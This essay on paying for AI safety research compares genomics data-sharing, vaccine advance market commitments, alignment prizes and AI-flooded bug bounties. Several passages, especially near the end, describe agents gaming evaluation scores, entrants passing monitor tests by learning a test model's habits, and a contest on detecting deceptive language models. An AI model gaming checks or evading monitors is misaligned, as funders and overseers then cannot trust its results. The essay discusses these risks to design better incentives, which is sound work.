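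Scale probably explains part of the difference, because a small laboratory cannot get the prices of a national sequencing centre. Routine tests also follow a fixed procedure, whereas researchers have to work out how to answer a new question. So the fear that interpretation would soon dominate every budget was exaggerated. Still, if the British laboratory's sequencing materials had been free and nothing else had changed, each case would have cost at least £2,000. Costs have a floor like this when a cheap input cannot replace the others.

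A laboratory cannot answer some questions about variants by spending more on analysis. A *variant of uncertain significance* is a difference in DNA that nobody can yet classify as harmful or harmless, and doctors generally should not base treatment on one. Sequencing more people turns up more of these variants, and classifying one often requires health information about many people who have it. If one person in 10,000 has a variant, a laboratory that has tested 20,000 people will have seen it about twice, and a company that has tested a million will have seen it about 100 times.

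That gives an advantage to whoever has the largest database. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, some variants of which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. For years it was the main provider of tests for them in the United States. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, and competitors began selling their own tests almost at once. But Myriad had stopped contributing to a public database years earlier, and the ruling did not require it to hand over its records of what each variant meant. Those records were what Teece calls a complementary asset, and others could not easily copy them. Competitors could read the genes cheaply but had to rebuild the knowledge of what the variants meant, partly by pooling their results in a public archive called ClinVar.

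Other companies have built private collections. Customers of 23andMe paid for their own genetic tests, and many also answered health surveys. In 2018 GSK invested $300 million in the company and became its exclusive partner in using the data to find new drugs. Regeneron, a drug company, led a group of firms that paid to sequence the protein-coding genes of UK Biobank's volunteers. Other researchers got those data after an exclusive period, because UK Biobank required it. Regeneron also has a much larger collection from work with other partners, most of which outsiders cannot use on similar terms. It used the same cheap technology in both cases, and whether it shared the data depended on its agreement with whoever supplied the samples.

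### How closely safety research resembles sequencing

Funders could compare sequencing laboratories by cost because sequencing has a measurable output. NHGRI could define an acceptable base as one with at most a 1 per cent chance of error, and laboratories could read each part of a genome 30 times so that random errors largely cancelled out. Safety research has no comparable unit of output. A funder can count agent-hours or improvements on a test, but agents sometimes raise the score without solving the problem, and repeating the work doesn't remove errors that all the agents share.

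Genomic data is also standardised, so a genome sequenced in Iceland fits into the same database as one sequenced in Cambridge. The human genome changes so slowly that a sequence from 2001 is still useful. A finding about one AI model, by contrast, may not apply to the next. The closest counterpart in AI safety to the reference genome may be a well-designed set of tests or a formal specification, which would be expensive to produce but would make every later study cheaper. Funders would have to keep updating it, as they do with benchmarks.

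Genomics has always had large public buyers. The first public draft of the human genome cost roughly $300 million, and the NIH paid 50 to 60 per cent of it. When sequencing became cheaper in the early 2000s, NHGRI paid large centres for general capacity and invited scientists to propose what to sequence. According to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, many of the best ideas were likely to come from "investigators with important questions but no data". Governments are still major customers. In November 2026 Ultima Genomics announced a large award from Singapore's national precision medicine programme.

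The leading AI developers pay for much of the safety research themselves. A rule attached to public grants would therefore not bind them, just as the Bermuda Principles did not bind Celera. The Human Genome Project could still end Celera's control by sequencing the same genes, because human DNA was available to everyone. But a government laboratory that wanted to repeat an experiment on a closed model would need either the developer's agreement or a legal requirement, such as the AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule.

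Safety research should be easier to share than genomic data in only one respect, privacy. A training method or an automated test usually contains no personal data, so a developer could post it within 24 hours, as the genome laboratories did with their sequences. Records of real conversations with AI systems are more like medical records and would need controlled access like UK Biobank's. Findings that could help attackers, such as a reliable way to defeat a safeguard, would also need controlled access.

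## Grants, prizes, bounties and advance commitments

Genome laboratories shared their data because their funders required it. A charity or government that wants more publicly available AI safety research can likewise pay researchers in advance (*push funding*) or promise to pay for results (*pull funding*). Either way, researchers earn more from work that mostly benefits other people, which narrows the gap between private and social returns. The two methods differ in who bears the cost of failure and how much the funder needs to know.

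Suppose a study costs $60,000 and no developer will pay for it. One team has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has 10 per cent. Only the teams know their chances, so a funder may give a grant to the weaker one. If the funder instead promises $150,000 to any team that succeeds, the stronger team can expect $75,000 on average and goes ahead, while the weaker one can expect only $15,000 and stays out. However, the stronger team must find the $60,000 first and may lose it.

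If agents cut the cost to $6,000, more teams can afford that risk. But entering is now worthwhile on average for any team with more than a 4 per cent chance of success, down from 40 per cent, so the offer no longer separates strong teams from weak ones. To restore the old threshold, the funder has to cut the reward to $15,000.

A grant can also include computing power or access to a model. Prize entrants have to find these themselves, so a prize does little for those who lack them.

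### Grants for automated research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed grants of $100 million or more for automated safety labour. Hobbhahn thinks funders should spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, and that hiring alone cannot absorb that much so quickly. The grants would pay for computing and model use for any team that finds a way to use them to improve safety at scale. Companies could apply if they published the work in enough detail to benefit the public. Suitable projects include monitoring AI agents and automatically searching for situations in which a model misbehaves. Apollo is building a monitoring product, so it could benefit from the grants.

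Several readers objected, and one worried that agents would raise whatever score the funder chose without making anything safer. For example, a team might count the "egregiously misaligned" concepts it finds inside a model, but a well-behaved model may also need a concept of bad behaviour to recognise it. Hobbhahn accepts this risk and replies that if teams always game the measures, funders will at least learn to stop the programme. Learning this could be expensive, because at the illustrative prices used earlier, $100 million would buy 100,000 high-scoring training methods, and testing them all in real products would cost another $200 million.

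Another reader pointed out that funders have too few staff to assess grants, so a new programme would take attention from existing ones. A third asked what an outside group could offer that a developer's own team could not, since the developer has better models and more money. The best answer is probably independence, because an outside group can work on problems that do little for any developer's products, and its funder can require it to publish.

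The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has awarded a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. This is still push funding, because those conditions concern inputs rather than results. Resolution plans to have researchers and AI agents work together on theory and on small and medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs. That avoids the most expensive kind of computing, but someone else will have to test whether the findings hold in frontier models. Some of the money will also go towards competing for scarce staff, since Resolution pays well above the norm for charities and universities.

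For comparison, the non-profit FAR.AI raised just over $30 million from several funders in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers researchers grants and access to computing. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that governments, charities and companies contributed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project could add cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Such credits do not give access to a model's weights. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026, but its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme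 in 2026 is unlikely.

Public grants can lead developers to spend less of their own money. Funders can limit this by asking applicants why the market won't do the work, which is one of the criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

Philanthropic funders may soon be much shorter of people to assess applications than of money. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* cites an estimate that pledges by Anthropic's co-founders could be worth $37.8 billion if the company goes public. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever donated, though the pledges are not all for AI safety.

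### Pooling research through a fund or an insurer

Developers could also share the cost of safety research among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this voluntarily when they set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. The organisation managing the fund announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, then took over the fund and will spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

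The three developers in the opening example show why a voluntary pool is hard to sustain. If they bought the efficient three studies together, they would spend $180,000 and receive benefits worth $315,000. If each paid in proportion to its benefit, B would net $45,000 and C about $26,000. But B would gain $50,000 and C $30,000 by paying nothing and using the one study that A buys alone. Both would therefore rather stay out, unless A paid more than its proportional share.

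Trout proposes making membership compulsory through insurance. The law would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably with a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would pay for accidents at any of its members, so it would gain from research that made all of them safer and from sharing the results. It could also demand inspections as a condition of cover, which a charity cannot do.

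However, if the insurer's policies pay out at most $20 billion, it saves no more by preventing a $1 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one. Trout also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or settled for box-ticking. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would be hard to replace if it did the job badly.

### How an advance market commitment works

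A prize usually pays once for a solution, while an *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a specified product if someone produces it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, review the theory and the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

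The scheme addresses the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can press it to accept a price that barely covers the cost of each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. The commitment sets the terms before the company invests.

Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year got 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. According to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, 2020), the fund added $3.50 to the price of early doses. The company would receive $7 for each of its first 64 million doses and at most $3.50 for each of the other 236 million.

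Tying the money to capacity was important because, under a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

### The dispute over the vaccine money

By 2020 the scheme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same organisation bought for poor countries over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

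MSF argues that the commitment did not speed up research, because one pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and other manufacturers had already started developing theirs. It also objects that Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the money, and that shortages between 2012 and 2014 left an estimated 26 million children without access.

MSF also considers the price too high. Kremer and colleagues reply that what matters is the lowest price a company would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower price had only a 4 per cent chance of driving the companies away. The result depends on what else donors could have done with the money saved by offering $2.

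The rotavirus comparison is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up supply, but it rests on one other vaccine, and the outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* call for further checks on the estimates. MSF has the better case on research, because Kremer and colleagues themselves describe the vaccine as a "technologically close target", for which the main problem was building enough capacity.

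That limits the lesson for AI safety, because a published training method can be used without building a factory. An advance commitment makes more sense for things that somebody has to supply repeatedly, such as secure computing equipment or expert audits.

Vaccine schemes also ask recipient countries to pay part of the price, which stops donors from wasting money on a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. Co-payment works less well for AI safety. An AI developer's willingness to pay part of the price of an auditing tool reflects the tool's private return, so a co-payment requirement would exclude a tool that mainly protected the public.

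### Earlier alignment prizes

Funders have offered prizes for alignment research since at least 2017. The table shows four of them.

| Prize | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | 17 | About $50,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records that entries to the AI Alignment Prize, the oldest of these, fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. It lists the organisers' time and a lack of prestige as the bottlenecks.

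Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ELK proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The winning proposals were promising but did not solve the problem. The Center published counterexamples as it found them, and later entries had to overcome all of them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that awards were at the Center's discretion.

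The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered money for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a prize pool of about $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each. None met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize, so the organisers kept most of the money, which a grant programme would have spent whatever the researchers found.

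The organisers tested entries on models that entrants could not use, which made it harder to win with a task that exploited one model's quirks. The winning tasks still had some weaknesses. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* noticed that the right answer in one winning logic task always seemed to be "yes". Later and larger models also reversed the trend on several winning tasks.

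The four prizes together attracted fewer than 500 entries. SafeBench rewarded new safety benchmarks, and a panel assessed each one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Panels can assess a hundred entries that take people weeks to prepare, but perhaps not the thousands that agents can produce overnight.

### What cheap entries do to a prize

In a standard economic model of a contest, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all the money that entrants spend. If the prize is *V*, an entrant that spends *x* when total spending is *X* expects to gain

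V·x/X − x

It keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V·(X − x)/X² = 1. With *n* identical entrants, each spends X/n, and therefore

X = V·(n − 1)/n

Ten entrants competing for $1 million therefore spend $900,000 in total, whatever an entry costs. If they may each submit as many entries as they like and judging costs $500 an entry, a hundredfold fall in the cost of an entry has this effect:

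| Cost of an entry | Entrants' spending | Entries | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $900,000 | 90 | $45,000 |
| $100 | $900,000 | 9,000 | $4.5 million |

The organiser gets a hundred times as many attempts, but judging them now costs 4.5 times as much as the prize. Most of the extra attempts may be redundant. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of solving the problem, 90 entries give a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and about 460 raise it to 99 per cent. The other 8,540 add almost nothing, yet judging them costs $4.27 million. Entries by copies of the same AI model are not fully independent, so even the first few hundred may improve the odds by less than this calculation suggests.

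The model leaves out prestige and future business, which also motivate entrants. Teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, for example. These motives make a prize better value, but they don't reduce the cost of judging.

### Bug bounties under pressure

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws. The curl project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that its bounty had paid more than $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each. When only about one report in 25 was valid, the average report was still worth about $46 to its sender, probably far more than it cost an agent to write.

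Stenberg first tried other remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and someone banned from reporting could open a new account the next day.

The bounty ended at the start of February 2026, and the worthless reports soon stopped. But Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes a new problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and they were much better. By late May the project was getting more than one a day. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg describes working longer hours than ever to deal with the reports.

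Ending the bounty probably discouraged people from sending careless reports, but AI models also improved during those months, so it may not be the only cause of the improvement. Good reports are still arriving in large numbers, which suggests that many people will look for flaws in curl without a bounty. For this project at least, the shortage is now in checking reports and fixing flaws.

Other programmes have also changed or closed:

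- The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 per cent going to people who found flaws and 20 per cent to repairs. HackerOne, which runs it, thinks AI has upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.
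- Node.js, a volunteer project that relied on this fund, stopped paying for reports but still accepts them, as Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* explains.
- Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March 2026, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).
- The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false alarms or of low quality.

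AI developers run their own bounties, but they pay for the faults they want to know about. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a Google scheme that rewarded reports of ways to steal sensitive information but excluded tricks that make a model produce forbidden content.

### Fees, deposits and automatic scoring

An organiser facing 9,000 entries can charge an entry fee, offer a smaller prize or find a cheaper way to judge. The table gives the contest model's results for each option, assuming an entry still costs $100 to produce.

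| Change | Entries | Spent on research | Fees paid | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | $900,000 | None | $4.5 million |
| Entry fee of $500 | 1,500 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Entry fee of $9,900 | 90 | $9,000 | $891,000 | $45,000 |
| Prize cut to $10,000 | 90 | $9,000 | None | $45,000 |
| Automatic scoring at $5 an entry | 9,000 | $900,000 | None | $45,000 |

An entry fee equal to the cost of judging covers that cost. But entrants count the fee as part of their spending, so they do less research, and people without money may not enter. Cutting the prize reduces entries as well as a high fee does and costs the organiser less. A small prize may still attract good work. One reader of Oscar Delaney's essay on prizes, discussed below, thought that a blog's modest book-review contest had found more talent than some lavish essay prizes.

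A refundable deposit targets bad entries more precisely than a fee. Suppose the organiser takes $1,000 and returns it if the entry meets a basic standard. A careful entrant whose work passes 95 per cent of the time expects to lose $50 per entry, and a careless one who passes 10 per cent of the time expects to lose $900. A deposit might have saved curl's old bounty, but it would do little to reduce the large number of reports arriving now, because most senders would get their money back. A fee would also reduce the number of good reports, and a security project needs people to report serious flaws.

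Automatic scoring preserves the research and removes most of the judging cost, but someone has to build the test. Suppose the test costs $500,000 to build and judges cost $500 per entry. With 90 entries, judges are much cheaper, at $45,000. With 9,000, judges cost $4.5 million, while automatic scoring costs $545,000 in all, including the test. The test becomes worth building at about 1,000 entries, so cheap labour strengthens the case for it by increasing the number of entries.

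The test must also resist gaming. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a contest with a $1 million prize for the first open-source AI system to score above 90 per cent on a coding benchmark. The organisers began collecting the test problems only after the 616 teams had submitted their systems, so no team could have trained on them. Schmidt Sciences uses a related design in a grant programme on detecting deception by language models. Red teams compete against blue teams, which have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is.

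Funders can also offer prizes for better ways of judging research. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge round 2 results* reports on a contest to find scalable ways to assess research claims.

### What a funder can specify in advance

Pull funding works only if the funder can describe the result it wants. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney, posting as OscarD (2026), considers hardware the most promising area. A funder could, for example, specify in detail the cost and quality of a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment well enough, and places methods for controlling untrustworthy models between the two.

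Even a clear specification can leave a way to win without solving the problem. The last column of the table gives some possibilities.

| Result | Can a funder specify it? | How an entrant might pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Device that prevents training | Largely | Block the attacks that judges try, but not others |
| Finding a secret trigger that the organiser has planted in a model | Yes, since the organiser knows the answer | Detect traces of the planting, which natural faults would not leave |
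| Monitor that catches a misbehaving model | Partly | Learn the habits of the model used in the test |
| Proof that software meets a requirement | Yes, once someone has written the requirement | Exploit something the requirement leaves out |
| Evidence that a new model is honest | No agreed test | Write a persuasive report |

Cheap labour makes these weaknesses more dangerous because it increases the number of entries. If a worthless entry has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing a test, 90 such entries produce at least one false winner about 9 per cent of the time, and 9,000 almost always do. Requiring entries to pass a second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the chance for 9,000 entries to below 1 per cent. But the second test would not help if it had the same flaw as the first and agents had learned to exploit it.

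*Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes committing billions of dollars to prizes and similar schemes. One reader objected that automated researchers can already work on any problem with a precise and reliable score, as they did on weak-to-strong supervision, so prizes would be least necessary where their rules are easiest to write. The author replied that agents do best when a score rises gradually as they get closer to a solution, and that prizes should target problems with a clear end point but no measure of progress towards it, such as building a model with formally proven properties.

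The reply is convincing for the few problems of that kind. For problems with a gradual score, a funder can pay for the agents directly, which may cost a few thousand dollars, and spend the rest of the budget on checking. For problems with neither a score nor a clear end point, the funder has to rely on judges.

Relying on judges is risky because they can change the standard. The same proposal describes an earlier contest in which the prize organisation XPRIZE added rules midway and then withheld the grand prize, although several teams had passed the objective tests. The author suggests spending a few million dollars on defining and valuing the goals before offering any prizes. Ordinary grants would have to fund that work.

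Funders could instead reward work after they learn whether it was useful. A reader of Delaney's newsletter suggested a $1 billion scheme covering ten years of work. Juries would judge each year's work ten times, from one to ten years later, and award $10 million each time. Nobody would need to define the winning result in advance, and an entrant who fooled an early jury might not fool later ones. Delaney would wait even longer and have far more capable AI systems judge the work.

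The delay makes such prizes less useful to researchers who need money now. If investors want a 15 per cent annual return, a guaranteed $10 million in ten years is worth about $2.5 million today, and a small chance of winning it is worth far less. A team with cheap agents and a small experiment could wait that long, but one that needed a $63,000 training run would probably still need a grant.
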